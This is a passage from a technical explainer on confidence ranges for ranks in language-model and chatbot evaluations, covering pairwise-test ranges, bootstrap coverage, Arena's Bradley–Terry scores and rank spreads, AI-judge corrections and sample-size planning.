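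If every significant result is correct, the w systems that tested as significantly better than a given system are in fact better, so that system cannot rank above w + 1. The systems that tested as significantly worse are also worse, so the given system cannot rank below w + 1 + e. The range can miss the true rank only if at least one test gives a false result, and evaluators can control how often that happens.

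Ranges built from pairwise tests need no special treatment for equal systems. A test that places one of two equal systems above the other is wrong by definition. As long as no test makes that mistake, each equal system is among the other's e, and its range includes every place the equal systems could take. Bazylik, Mogstad and colleagues point out in *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) that such ranges are therefore valid under either convention for the true rank of equal systems.

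Here is the method applied to the PersonaChat pool from Spot The Bot, using chi-square tests and the estimated 65 decisive judgments per pair. The counts w and e come from the uncorrected tests. The Holm column corrects for all 15 tests.

| Bot | w | e | Range, uncorrected | Range with Holm | Printed bootstrap range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blender | 0 | 1 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 1 |
| Lost in Conversation | 0 | 2 | 1–3 | 1–3 | 2–3 |
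| KVMemNN | 1 | 1 | 2–3 | 2–3 | 2–3 |
| Huggingface | 3 | 0 | 4 | 4–5 | 4 |
| BERT | 4 | 0 | 5 | 4–5 | 5 |
| Weak | 5 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

In the bootstrap, the results against the other four bots separated Blender from Lost in Conversation. A direct test between the two ignores those results, so Blender no longer ranks first alone.

The ranges also remove the apparent contradiction in the top three bots' pairwise results, because ranges of 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3 are compatible.

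### From Koehn to Mogstad

Researchers had ranked competitors by testing them in pairs before Koehn did. In *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (2018), Al Mohamad, Goeman and van Zwet mention a 2007 comparison of Dutch hospitals that used this approach. The hospital comparison did not correct for the number of tests, and Koehn does not mention a correction either.

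The statistician Sture Holm added a method in a 2013 report. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (Chandra and Xie, 2025) describes it as the same kind of count, with Holm's step-down correction applied to the tests that involve one system.

Mogstad and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2024, put the method on a more general footing. Their procedure compares the systems' overall scores instead of their head-to-head results, so it works for any score with a measurable sampling error:

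1. Compute the difference between the system's score and each other system's score, along with the standard error of each difference.
2. Find a multiplier c such that the intervals "difference ± c × standard error" all contain the true differences at once, in 95% of samples.
3. Count the intervals that lie entirely on one side of zero. Those systems are significantly better or worse.
4. Form the range from the counts, as above.

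The second step can use the bootstrap. In *csranks*, a paper on software for the procedure, Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024) obtain c by simulating the largest standardized difference many times. This avoids Hall and Miller's problem because the simulation estimates how much score differences vary, for which resampling works, rather than how much ranks vary.

Mogstad and colleagues illustrate the procedure with five areas of the United States, ranked by how well children from poor families do as adults:

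| Area | Estimated score | Standard error | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linton | 0.608 | 0.014 | 1 |
| Gordon | 0.443 | 0.010 | 2–4 |
| Trenton | 0.433 | 0.010 | 2–4 |
| Jordan | 0.413 | 0.050 | 2–5 |
| Albany | 0.331 | 0.002 | 4–5 |

Trenton scores significantly below Linton and significantly above Albany, while its differences from Gordon and Jordan could be due to chance. So w = 1 and e = 2, and Trenton's range is 2–4. Jordan has the widest range because its score is the least precise.

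The same procedure would work for mean win rates. In PersonaChat, Blender leads Lost in Conversation by 0.082, or about 2.2 standard deviations. That would exceed the threshold of 1.96 for a single test. But Blender's range depends on five comparisons at once, for which the multiplier c is about 2.5, so in this basic version its range is again 1–2.

### Coverage for one system or for all

A set of 95% ranges can have marginal or simultaneous coverage. Marginal coverage means that each system's range, taken on its own, contains its true rank in at least 95% of samples. Simultaneous coverage means that in at least 95% of samples, all the ranges contain their systems' true ranks.

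The gap between marginal and simultaneous coverage grows with the number of systems. On a leaderboard of 50 models, 95% marginal coverage allows an average of 2.5 wrong ranges per sample. Marginal coverage for one model requires a correction for its 49 comparisons, while simultaneous coverage requires one for all 1,225 pairs. With a Bonferroni correction, a difference between two models must exceed about 3.3 standard errors for marginal coverage and 4.1 for simultaneous coverage.

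Among the PersonaChat bots, the Huggingface bot has different marginal and simultaneous ranges. Its mean win rate is 0.104 higher than BERT's, or about 2.76 standard deviations. That is above the multiplier of about 2.5 for the five comparisons that involve Huggingface, so its marginal range is 4. But it is below the multiplier of about 2.85 for all 15 pairs, so Huggingface's simultaneous range is 4–5. In the example with five American areas, the two kinds of range are identical, even though the simultaneous ranges give a stronger guarantee.

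The kind of coverage a reader needs depends on how they use the ranking. Someone who decided in advance to look up one model can rely on marginal coverage. Someone who scans the whole table, or looks up the range of whichever model came first, is choosing a model because of its result, which marginal coverage does not account for. Al Mohamad and colleagues make a related criticism of Holm's method, which corrects for each institution's comparisons separately and so is enough only for a reader interested in a single institution.

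Al Mohamad and colleagues base their own simultaneous ranges on Tukey's honest significant difference test, a standard method for comparing all pairs of averages. The ranges have exactly the intended 95% coverage when all the systems are equal, and higher coverage when no two are equal.

A test can also get the direction of a difference wrong, by declaring the worse of two systems better. The worse system is then counted as better, which can make the range wrong even though the test did not falsely reject "no difference". Mogstad and colleagues therefore require the correction to limit false directions as well as false differences.

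### Two simulations compared

Koehn compared test-based and bootstrap ranges in the simulation with 15 imaginary translation systems. The tests were sign tests at the 5% level. A violation is a range that misses the system's true rank, and the figures are averages over 400 runs:

| Judgments | Method | Average range | Violations | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Pairwise tests | 8.1 ranks | 0.8% | 1.0 |
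| 10,000 | Bootstrap | 4.6 ranks | 3.4% | 1.8 |
| 50,000 | Pairwise tests | 4.5 ranks | 0.9% | 2.0 |
| 50,000 | Bootstrap | 2.9 ranks | 2.1% | 5.3 |

Both methods had error rates below the 5% that the ranges allow, but the bootstrap ranges were much narrower. With 10,000 judgments, the bootstrap produced ranges about as narrow as the pairwise tests did with 50,000. These results support Koehn's preference for the bootstrap and WMT's decision to adopt it.

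However, the comparison is not quite fair to the tests. Each sign test used only the judgments between two systems, while the bootstrap's mean win rates also used each system's results against the others. Some of the bootstrap's advantage therefore comes from using more of the data, and tests on overall scores would gain from this too.

A more recent simulation, in Neuhof and Benjamini's *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026), gave a much less favourable result for the bootstrap. They simulated benchmark scores rather than votes, scoring every model numerically on the same items and ranking the models by average score. They varied the number of models (10 or 30), the number of scores per model (10 or 200), the amount of noise and the intended coverage. In some runs, all the models had different true scores. In others, they made some models equal by replacing their true scores with the average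 of those scores.

For the test-based ranges, they compared each pair of models with a paired t-test, which uses the differences between the two models' scores on the same items. They then applied Holm's correction separately to the two ends of each model's range, with half of the permitted error rate for each end, which gives marginal coverage. For equal models, they used the strict definition of coverage, which requires a range to contain every rank the group could take.

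| | Coverage, no equal models | Coverage, some equal models |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.984 | 0.661 |
| Pairwise tests with Holm | 0.999 | 0.984 |

These averages mix runs with intended coverage of 90%, 95% and 98%. The detailed results make it possible to look at the 95% level alone:

| | Bootstrap, no equal models | Bootstrap, some equal models | Tests, some equal models |
|---|---|---|---|
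| 10 models | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| 30 models | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.99 |

As the theory predicts, the bootstrap does worse with more models, and extra data helps little. With 30 models, some of them equal, its coverage was about 0.57 with either 10 or 200 scores per model. With 10 models, the same increase in scores raised coverage only from 0.71 to about 0.77.

Some of these failures result from the strict definition. If three models share places 2–4, a range of 2–3 counts as a miss, although many readers would find it harmless. Under the convention that gives all three rank 2, the bootstrap's coverage would probably be higher. It would still be too low in large groups of equal systems, where the lowest scorers' ranges often exclude even the group's best rank.

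The tests achieve their coverage with wider ranges than the bootstrap's. In runs with 30 models, no two of them equal, the ends of a 95% range were about six ranks apart on average with the tests and fewer than three with the bootstrap. The bootstrap's coverage was already 0.98 in those runs, so the extra width added very little coverage.

The two simulations are consistent. Koehn drew each system's average quality at random from a continuous range, so no two systems were exactly equal and each had a single true rank. Neuhof and Benjamini also found that the bootstrap worked well under that condition. It failed in their runs with equal models, which Koehn's simulation did not include.

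The number of systems within about one standard error of each other determines which simulation is the better guide. Koehn chose evenly distributed qualities because the win rates in the 2012 translation contest looked that way, apart from an occasional weak outlier. The PersonaChat bots also differ clearly, except for the top three. Bootstrap ranges are probably adequate for such pools. A leaderboard with dozens of models, several of them within a few points of each other, is closer to the runs with equal models, so test-based ranges are safer. Neuhof and Benjamini have applied their test-based ranges to votes from Arena.

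### Small samples, repeated looks and negligible differences

The ranges of Mogstad and colleagues have their stated coverage only approximately, and only in large samples. For polls in which each person picks one party, Bazylik and colleagues construct ranges that are valid for any number of respondents. To test whether party A has more support than party B, they apply a one-sided sign test to the people who chose either party. For 9 votes against 2, the p-value is 0.033, half the two-sided value. They then use Holm's correction to turn the p-values into ranges. The same method works for decisive judgments between two chatbots if the judgments are independent.

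Exact ranges can be narrower than approximate ones. In survey data from Greater Melbourne in 2019, Bazylik and colleagues found that the exact range for the Green Party contained only rank 4, while bootstrap intervals for the differences in support gave a range of 3 to 7. In some other regions, the bootstrap-based ranges were slightly narrower.

Chandra and Xie's method also guarantees coverage in finite samples, and does so for a wider class of data. It simulates the random noise in the data and keeps the rankings that could plausibly have produced the observed results. The guarantee assumes that all true scores are distinct, so it does not extend to exactly equal systems.

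All these methods assume that evaluators fix the sample size in advance and compute the ranges once, but public leaderboards collect data continuously and people check them repeatedly. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models and computed ranges 200 times as the data grew. Although the ranges had a nominal error rate of 5%, at least one false statement appeared in 30% to 51% of runs.

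Their solution replaces p-values with bets. To compare chatbots A and B, a hypothetical gambler starts with one unit of money and stakes a quarter of the current capital on A before every decisive judgment. Each win multiplies the capital by 1.25 and each loss by 0.75. If A is no better than B, the capital does not grow on average, and by a theorem of Ville, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The evaluator can therefore check after every judgment and declare A better as soon as the capital reaches 20. Being able to check at any time takes some extra judgments compared with a single planned chi-square test. That test would be significant after 60 wins and 40 losses, when the capital is only 6.6. After 120 wins and 80 losses, the capital is 43.

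Khosravi and Huo combine many such bets into ranges for all models, but their method needs every model's score on the same items, so it does not apply to votes between pairs. They credit Gu and colleagues with a version for pairwise votes, which uses a Bonferroni correction. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) runs two bets for each pair of models, one in each direction, and stops when either grows large enough. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) addresses the case where earlier results determine which pairs people judge next. In its experiments, as this selection became stronger, intervals stayed valid only if the calculation gave more weight to judgments that were less likely to be collected.

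With very large samples, by contrast, the ranges shrink to single ranks even when the differences are too small to matter. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, suggest testing whether a difference exceeds a chosen margin instead of zero. On a benchmark of exam questions, they used a margin of two percentage points of accuracy. For chatbots, an evaluator could require evidence that a win rate is above 0.52. A model that wins 51% of 20,000 decisive judgments against another would then no longer count as better, and the two would share a wider range. Evaluators should set the margin before they see the results, or choose it on one part of the data and compute the ranges on the rest.

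## How the Arena leaderboard reports uncertain ranks

On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) listed 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. These models form 90,951 pairs, so the average is about 100 votes per pair, but the actual counts vary enormously. If Arena withdrew one model before another arrived, voters have never compared the two. Arena also deliberately shows some pairs more often than others. Chiang and colleagues describe concentrating votes on models of similar strength, whose order is the least certain. On 18 November, the first-placed model had only 4,273 votes in total, while one older model had 194,909.

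Visitors can keep chatting with both anonymous models until one seems better. The names appear after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast once the names are visible do not count towards the ranking.

A mean win rate requires a result for every pair of models, and many cells of Arena's win-rate matrix are almost certainly empty. Averaging only the filled cells would favor models that were paired with weak opponents. Arena instead fits one score to each model, so that the differences between scores match the recorded votes as closely as possible. Two models that were never paired can then be compared through the opponents they share.

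### The Bradley–Terry score

In the Bradley–Terry model, every chatbot i has a strength ξᵢ, and the probability that i beats j depends only on the difference:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ξᵢ − ξⱼ))

The odds of a win are therefore e^(ξᵢ − ξⱼ), and odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If A beats B 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1. If B also beats C 60% of the time, then under the model the odds of A beating C are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, a 69% chance, even if nobody has compared A with C.

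Arena prints the scores on the scale of Elo, the rating system for chess players, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

In a dataset of about 140,000 votes from 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led OpenAI's o3 by 44 points. Since 10^(−44/400) = 0.776, the predicted probability of a win is 1/1.776 = 0.56. Other gaps convert as follows:

| Gap in points | Predicted probability for the higher-scoring model |
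|---|---|
| 2 | 0.503 |
| 7 | 0.510 |
| 44 | 0.563 |
| 100 | 0.640 |
| 200 | 0.760 |
| 400 | 0.909 |

To find the scores, a computer looks for the values that make the recorded votes most probable. If W(i,j) is again the number of times i beat j, and p(i,j) is the probability from the formula, the likelihood of all the votes is the product, over all pairs, of

p(i,j)^W(i,j) × p(j,i)^W(j,i)

At the maximum, the slope of the logarithm of this product is zero in every direction. For model i, with N(i,j) votes between i and j, that means

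Σⱼ N(i,j) × p(i,j) = Σⱼ W(i,j)

The left side is the number of wins that the scores predict for i against the opponents it met, and the right side is the number it won. A model that met mostly strong opponents can therefore have few wins and still get a high score. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the predicted wins, so a score of 1,500 is meaningful only relative to other scores.

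In the earlier example of uneven opponents, a chatbot won 40% of its judgments against a strong rival and 90% against a weak one, so its pooled win rate was 0.45 or 0.85 depending on how often it met each. If those are the only judgments, Bradley–Terry gives the same score gaps in both cases, with the chatbot 70 points below the strong rival and 382 above the weak one.

### What the model assumes

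The Bradley–Terry model gives each chatbot a single strength, so it cannot represent cycles. In the earlier example, the preferences of the three groups of judges make A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each two-thirds of the time. With equal numbers of votes per pair, all three chatbots get the same score, and the model predicts 50% for each match-up even though the votes split 67 to 33.

When the model fits badly, the scores also depend on how often each pair meets, even if the chatbots and judges stay the same. If the pair A and B had nine times as many votes as either other pair, A would score 100 points above B. C would score halfway between them, although C beats A two-thirds of the time.

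Arena corrects for this by giving more weight to votes from rare pairings. Chiang and colleagues divide each vote's contribution by the probability of choosing that pair, so that the scores estimate what would happen if all pairs were equally common. In the example, this makes the three chatbots tie again. Researchers quoted in the University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) found that Bradley–Terry rankings were accurate only when models had similar numbers of comparisons, and that a new model could otherwise look stronger than it was. They preferred Glicko, a rating system from e-sports, for uneven data. Reweighting only partly solves this problem, because a new model still has few votes.

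The ranking model also assumes that each chatbot's strength stays constant. This is reasonable for downloaded weights, but a company can change a hosted model without notice. Arena at first combined the votes for the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. When Chiang and colleagues separated them, the March version scored 1201 and the June version 1152. They could not tell whether visitors really preferred the March version. The mix of visitors and prompts might have changed, or the March version might have benefited from never being compared with later models.

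Some known influences on votes can go into the formula as extra terms. The exponent then contains ξᵢ − ξⱼ plus a coefficient for each influence, and fitting the formula estimates the coefficients together with the scores. Arena uses such terms for the style of the answers. It added two more in May 2026, when it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into anonymous comparisons. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), those votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. The extra terms correct for both effects if each is the same size for every model.

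### Ties in the fit

The Bradley–Terry formula does not allow for ties, so since 2023 Arena has counted each tie as half a win and half a loss. The 0.56 for a 44-point gap therefore includes half the ties and is not a win rate in the earlier sense. If a quarter of the votes were ties, it would correspond to about 44% wins and 31% losses, and the win rate among decisive judgments would be 0.58.

Counting ties this way pulls the scores together. Arena also publishes a ranking without ties, which in November 2026 left out 23% to 26% of the votes involving each of the top six models. The gap between first and fourth place was 24 points without ties and 19 with them, but the order at the top hardly changed.

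A more complete approach treats a tie as a third outcome. In a version that Rao and Kupper published in 1967, a judge prefers one side only if it seems better by more than a margin η:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ξᵢ − ξⱼ − η))

P(tie) = (e^(2η) − 1) × P(i beats j) × P(j beats i)

With η = 0.51, two equally strong chatbots tie 25% of the time. If one is 174 points stronger, ties fall to 20%. A high share of ties is therefore evidence that two chatbots are close in strength, and critics of dropping ties wanted to keep that information.

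With a single margin, the predicted share of ties is still the same for every equally matched pair. Researchers working on Arena's votes have since given each pair its own margin, so that two chatbots with similar answers can produce more ties than two with very different ones. Estimating 90,951 margins separately would be impractical, so they calculate each margin from a few numbers per chatbot.

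### How Arena has computed the uncertainty

Arena began in 2023 with the ordinary Elo method, which updates the scores after every vote:

new score = old score + K × (result − predicted probability)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. With K = 32, a win between two models with the same score raises the winner's score by 16 points and lowers the loser's by 16. As in the original TrueSkill, later votes count more than earlier ones, which only adds noise when the models do not change. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) note in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that a score fitted to all the votes at once converges to the true value, if one exists, but a running score like this never does.

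To steady the scores, the operators shuffled the votes into 1,000 different orders, ran Elo on each and combined the results. They also used the spread of the 1,000 runs as a confidence interval, but later called those intervals too wide. The spread shows how much a single run varies, and the combined score varies much less. It is also unclear whether the runs differed only in the order of the votes or also resampled them. Chiang and colleagues describe permutations, which only reorder the votes, but label the corresponding chart as bootstrapping, which resamples them.

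In December 2023, with more than 130,000 votes on over 40 models, Arena switched to Bradley–Terry scores and a true bootstrap, refitting all the scores to each resample. The order of the votes no longer affected the scores. The ranking stayed almost the same, but new models with few votes now had wider intervals, as they should.

The 2024 paper by Chiang and colleagues replaced resampling with a formula. The usual formula for the variance of fitted scores assumes that the Bradley–Terry probabilities are correct. The robust or "sandwich" formula does not:

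V = A⁻¹ B A⁻¹

A measures how sharply the likelihood curves around its maximum. B measures how much the individual votes scatter around their predicted probabilities. If the model is right, A and B are equal and V reduces to A⁻¹, the usual formula. Ties make A and B differ. Suppose two equally strong chatbots receive N votes, a quarter of them ties. The usual formula gives the difference between their strengths a variance of 4/N, as if every vote were a win or a loss. But a tie counted as half a win lies exactly on the prediction of 0.5, so the votes scatter less than that formula assumes. The sandwich formula accounts for this and gives 3/N, which makes the interval 13% narrower.

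In simulations with known scores, the sandwich intervals contained the true score about as often as intended, regardless of the number of models. The intervals account for random variation in the votes but not for cycles, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. If no single strength describes a chatbot, the interval surrounds the best-fitting strength.

For ranks, the paper goes further, because a rank depends on every model's score at once. It defines a joint region that contains the whole list of M true scores with 95% probability. The region consists of every list ξ for which

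(ξ̂ − ξ)ᵀ V⁻¹ (ξ̂ − ξ) ≤ c

where ξ̂ is the list of fitted scores. The left side is a squared distance from the fitted scores, measured in standard errors. In large samples it follows a chi-square distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom, and c is the value that this distribution exceeds 5% of the time. The chi-square distribution here sets the size of a region. It does not test any pair, although with two models c is the familiar 3.84.

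With 50 models, c is 66.3, so an interval for one score taken from the joint region extends √66.3 = 8.1 standard errors in each direction. An ordinary 95% interval extends 1.96, and one with a Bonferroni correction for 50 intervals extends 3.3. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that the joint region is conservative and also report ordinary intervals.

Each model's rank is then one plus the number of other models whose lowest plausible score exceeds its highest plausible score. With at least 95% probability, this method ranks no model below its true rank. It can rank many models too high, and several can share first place. Swapping "lowest" and "highest" would instead ensure, with the same probability, that no model is ranked too high.

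The team reports in the paper that it chose the sandwich intervals because they were narrower in large samples. According to the changelog, however, the public leaderboard used the bootstrap until 23 July 2025. Arena then switched to closed-form intervals, which closely matched the bootstrap ones and took a fraction of the computing time, and introduced an improved reweighting scheme the same day. Reweighting widened the intervals because a few heavily weighted votes carry more chance variation than many equal ones. The company, then called LMArena, released the code as a public package, *Arena-Rank*, which runs more than 30 times faster than the old code.

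### Raw rank and rank spread

The leaderboard now prints two ranks for each model. The raw rank is the model's place when all models are sorted by score, so no two models share one. The rank spread is Arena's name for a ranking range. Arena computes it from the 95% score intervals:

- Best rank = 1 + the number of models whose lower limit is above this model's upper limit.
- Worst rank = 1 + the number of other models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit.

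The best rank is the place a model would hold if its true score were at the top of its interval and every other model's were at the bottom of theirs. The worst rank is the place it would hold if its score were at the bottom and the others' were at the top.

Neuhof and Benjamini applied Arena's public code to the 140,000-vote dataset, using the 45 models with more than 2,000 votes each. These were the first eight:

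| Model | Score | 95% interval | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1126.47 | 1120.09–1132.86 | 1 |
| o3 | 1082.69 | 1076.17–1089.22 | 2–7 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 1081.35 | 1074.47–1088.23 | 2–7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro preview | 1077.86 | 1067.67–1088.04 | 2–8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1076.53 | 1069.29–1083.78 | 2–8 |
| Grok 3 preview | 1074.11 | 1066.47–1081.75 | 2–8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, experimental | 1069.55 | 1061.76–1077.34 | 2–8 |
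| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1063.81 | 1057.94–1069.68 | 4–8 |

For o3, the interval runs from 1076.17 to 1089.22. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro has a lower limit above 1089.22, so o3's best rank is 1 + 1 = 2. Six other models have an upper limit above 1076.17, namely Gemini 2.5 Pro and the five models from ChatGPT-4o to Llama 4 Maverick, whose intervals overlap with o3's. The worst rank is therefore 1 + 6 = 7. Llama 4 Maverick's upper limit is little more than a point above 1076.17.

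Arena treats two models as tied when their rank spreads overlap, which is a much looser criterion than overlapping score intervals. For example, the spreads of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash share ranks 4 to 7, but o3's score interval is entirely above Gemini 2.5 Flash's, and the gap of 18.9 points is about 4.2 standard errors. The spreads overlap because the models between the two could rank above or below both. As with bootstrap ranges, the difference in scores is a better basis for comparing two particular models.

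### The leaderboard in November 2026

On the board of 18 November 2026, Arena gave the leader a rank spread of 1–3, and one other model shared that spread. Both came from Google:

| Raw rank | Company | Score | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | 1526 ±10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| 2 | Google | 1522 ±5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| 3 | Meta | 1511 ±6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| 4 | Anthropic | 1507 ±6 | 15,793 | 3–10 |

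The third model could also be first under Arena's rule, so counting only the models with exactly the same spread as the leader understates how many could be first. By 22 November, Gemini 4 Carbon led with a score of 1527, 7 points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon. If those scores were exact, the leader would get 51% of the votes between the two, counting each tie as half a vote.

Further down the leaderboard, the rank spreads are much wider because the scores are closer together. On 18 November, only 32 points separated 50th place from 100th. The model in 90th place had 124,742 votes and an interval of ±2, but its rank spread was 79–102. The leader's interval was five times as wide, yet its spread covered only three ranks. A model's rank spread therefore depends on how many other models have similar scores as well as on how precisely Arena estimates its score.

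A lead based on few votes can be meaningless. One board in LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), dated 21 December 2025, had 52,096 votes for 178 models. The first-place model had 179 votes, a score of 1503 ±47 and a rank spread of 1–38.

### Overlapping intervals and significance tests

Arena's rule separates two models only if their 95% intervals do not overlap. This is stricter than testing the difference between their scores at the 5% level. Suppose the scores are independent and have the same standard error, s. The intervals do not overlap when the scores differ by more than 1.96s + 1.96s = 3.92s. The standard error of the difference is √2 × s, so the difference is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds 1.96 × √2 × s = 2.77s.

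For example, o3 led Llama 4 Maverick by 13.1 points. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 5.2 points, which gives a p-value of 0.011. A single test would therefore find a significant difference between the models, even though their intervals overlap.

The strictness varies with the precision of the two scores. When one interval is much wider than the other, the rule comes closer to an ordinary test:

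| Rule | Difference needed, in standard errors of the difference | Chance of separating two equal models |
|---|---|---|
| Single test at the 5% level | 1.96 | 5% |
| No overlap, ±10 against ±3 | 2.44 | 1.5% |
| No overlap, equally wide intervals | 2.77 | 0.6% |
| Bonferroni test for 44 comparisons | 3.25 | 0.1% |

New models, which have the widest intervals, therefore have less protection against a false separation from established ones.

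Arena's extra strictness works like a correction for multiple comparisons, but it does not increase with the number of models. Arena states no error rate for the rank spreads, either for one model or for all. Each score interval is meant to contain its true score 95% of the time, so among 427 models about 21 intervals would miss on average. Many of those misses leave the rank spreads correct, because a spread is wrong only when two intervals don't overlap even though the models are equal or their true order is reversed. If all scores are equally precise, a model with nine equal rivals has at most a 5% chance of being falsely separated from any of them. With 30 equal rivals, that chance could exceed 5%.

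Neuhof and Benjamini compared the rank spreads for the 45 models with ranges from pairwise tests. They used the same scores, accounted for their covariances and applied Holm's correction to each model's 44 comparisons, for 95% marginal coverage. The two methods gave the same range for 23 models. The test-based range was wider for 21 and narrower for one. Most of the wider ranges grew by one to three ranks. The largest change was for Claude Sonnet 4, from 27–32 to 25–35.

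GPT-4.1 is an example of why many ranges grew. The top of its score interval was one point below the bottom of the interval for a Qwen3 model in ninth place, so Arena's rule separated them and GPT-4.1's spread began at 10. The two scores differed by about 3.0 standard errors, with a one-sided p-value of 0.0015. Comparisons with eight stronger models had smaller p-values and had already passed the Holm test, which left a threshold of 0.025/36 = 0.0007 for the Qwen3 comparison. Its p-value was above that threshold, so the test-based range began at 9.

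At the bottom of the table, Holm's procedure is more lenient. Magistral Medium came last, but its interval overlapped with that of Mistral Small 3.1, two places above, so its rank spread was 43–45. The two models differed by only about 2.4 standard errors, with a one-sided p-value of 0.0075. But 42 other models had already been found significantly better than Magistral Medium, which raised the threshold to 0.025/2 = 0.0125. Mistral Small 3.1 was therefore also significantly better, and Magistral Medium's spread narrowed to 44–45.

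On this dataset, Arena's simple rule gave results close to those of a properly corrected method. The agreement may be weaker on the current board, which has more than nine times as many models and so needs a larger correction.

### Adding votes from AI judges

Human votes are slow to collect, so many evaluators ask a strong language model to judge instead. Its preferences may differ from people's, and more AI votes would only make the wrong answer look more certain. Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, use a small set of human votes to correct a large set of AI votes. In the simplest version, the estimate for each chatbot is

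AI win share on the large set − (AI win share − human win share on the small set)

Ties count as a win for neither side in this calculation. If the AI judge prefers a chatbot 70% of the time on the large set, that rate has to be corrected using the small set, which has both AI and human votes. If the judge prefers the chatbot 68% of the time there and people prefer it 60% of the time, the judge's rate is 0.08 too high, so the estimate is 0.70 − 0.08 = 0.62. Including the AI votes reduces the sampling error, and subtracting the difference from the human votes removes the judge's average bias.

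The team gets ranking ranges by building a joint region for all the win shares, much as Chiang and colleagues do for scores. The team counts one chatbot as better than another only if the first chatbot's win share is higher everywhere in the region. The resulting ranges have simultaneous coverage in large samples, but they are again wide. With 12 chatbots, two win shares must differ by about 4.6 standard errors before the method separates them.

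The team tested this on Arena votes for 12 chatbots, with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus as the AI judges. No one knows the true human ranking, so they used the ranges computed from all the human votes as the reference. Ranges from AI votes alone often conflicted with human preferences. Adding a small number of human votes made the ranges more likely to cover the ranking that the human votes supported.

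## How many judgments are needed to separate systems

More judgments narrow the ranking ranges but cost more money. Evaluators usually choose how many to collect using statistical power, the probability that a study will detect a difference of a given size if it exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power, which leaves a one in five chance of missing the difference.

For one pair of systems, the calculation goes as follows:

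1. The chi-square test is significant when the better system's observed win rate exceeds 1/2 + 1.96 × √(1/(4N)), where N is the number of decisive judgments.
2. Observed win rates vary around the true win rate p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N).
3. For 80% of samples to clear the threshold, p must lie 0.84 standard deviations above it. For 90%, it must lie 1.28 above.

Solving for N gives

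N = ( (0.98 + z × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 1/2) )²

where z is 0.84 or 1.28.

| True win rate | Decisive judgments for 80% power | For 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 47 | 61 |
| 0.65 | 85 | 113 |
| 0.60 | 194 | 259 |
| 0.55 | 783 | 1,047 |
| 0.52 | 4,903 | 6,563 |

Halving the distance between the win rate and one half roughly quadruples the number of judgments needed. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of whether language models favour their own answers to medical questions, puts the requirement at about 114 observations to detect a win rate of 0.65 with 90% power.

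Ties increase the number of judgments needed. At the tie shares of Spot The Bot's Dailydialog domain, getting 194 decisive judgments would take about 800 judgments, or 135 conversations per pair instead of the 45 used. Those 45 conversations gave an estimated 65 decisive judgments, so the test had only about a 35% chance of detecting a true win rate of 0.60 and reached 80% power only for win rates of about 0.67 or more. These figures are optimistic because the formula assumes independent judgments.

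### Choosing the win rate to plan for

The formula requires the true win rate, which nobody knows in advance. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, suggests a pilot study of 30 to 100 decisive judgments. In Lee's example, a pilot of 50 gives a win rate of 0.56, which implies about 731 judgments for 90% power. But the 95% interval runs from 0.42 to 0.70. If the true rate were 0.70, about 60 judgments would be enough, and if it were 0.50, no number would be enough. A pilot of this size can show that a difference is large, but it is too imprecise to choose between 500 judgments and 5,000. It seems safer to plan for the smallest difference that would matter in practice.

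The win rate also depends on what evaluators ask people to judge. Smith and colleagues compared a chatbot fine-tuned on dialogue with a version without that training. When workers chose between the two bots' replies at every turn, the fine-tuned bot won more turns in 93% of conversations. When workers compared two finished conversations, it won 70% of the comparisons. At those rates, reaching 80% power would take about 8 conversations judged turn by turn or 47 comparisons of finished conversations, although judging a conversation turn by turn takes more work than making one comparison.

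The number of judgments needed depends just as much on the prompts. Chiang and colleagues had an AI judge compare GPT-4 with Llama 2, an open model from 2023, on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games but only 53% on film recommendations. If those were the true rates, separating the models would take fewer than ten judgments on games but about 2,200 on films. An evaluator who chooses prompts that bring out differences therefore needs far fewer judgments, but the result applies only to that kind of prompt.

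Lee recommends curated questions when the budget is small, because preferences vary less from one question to the next. For model pairs with data from both Arena and MT-Bench, a fixed set of questions, this variation was about 1.5 times as high on Arena. However, Lee's figures do not show that MT-Bench produces more lopsided results. The median distance of win rates from one half was 0.285 on MT-Bench and 0.321 on Arena, though the two sets contain different model pairs.

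### From one pair to a whole ranking

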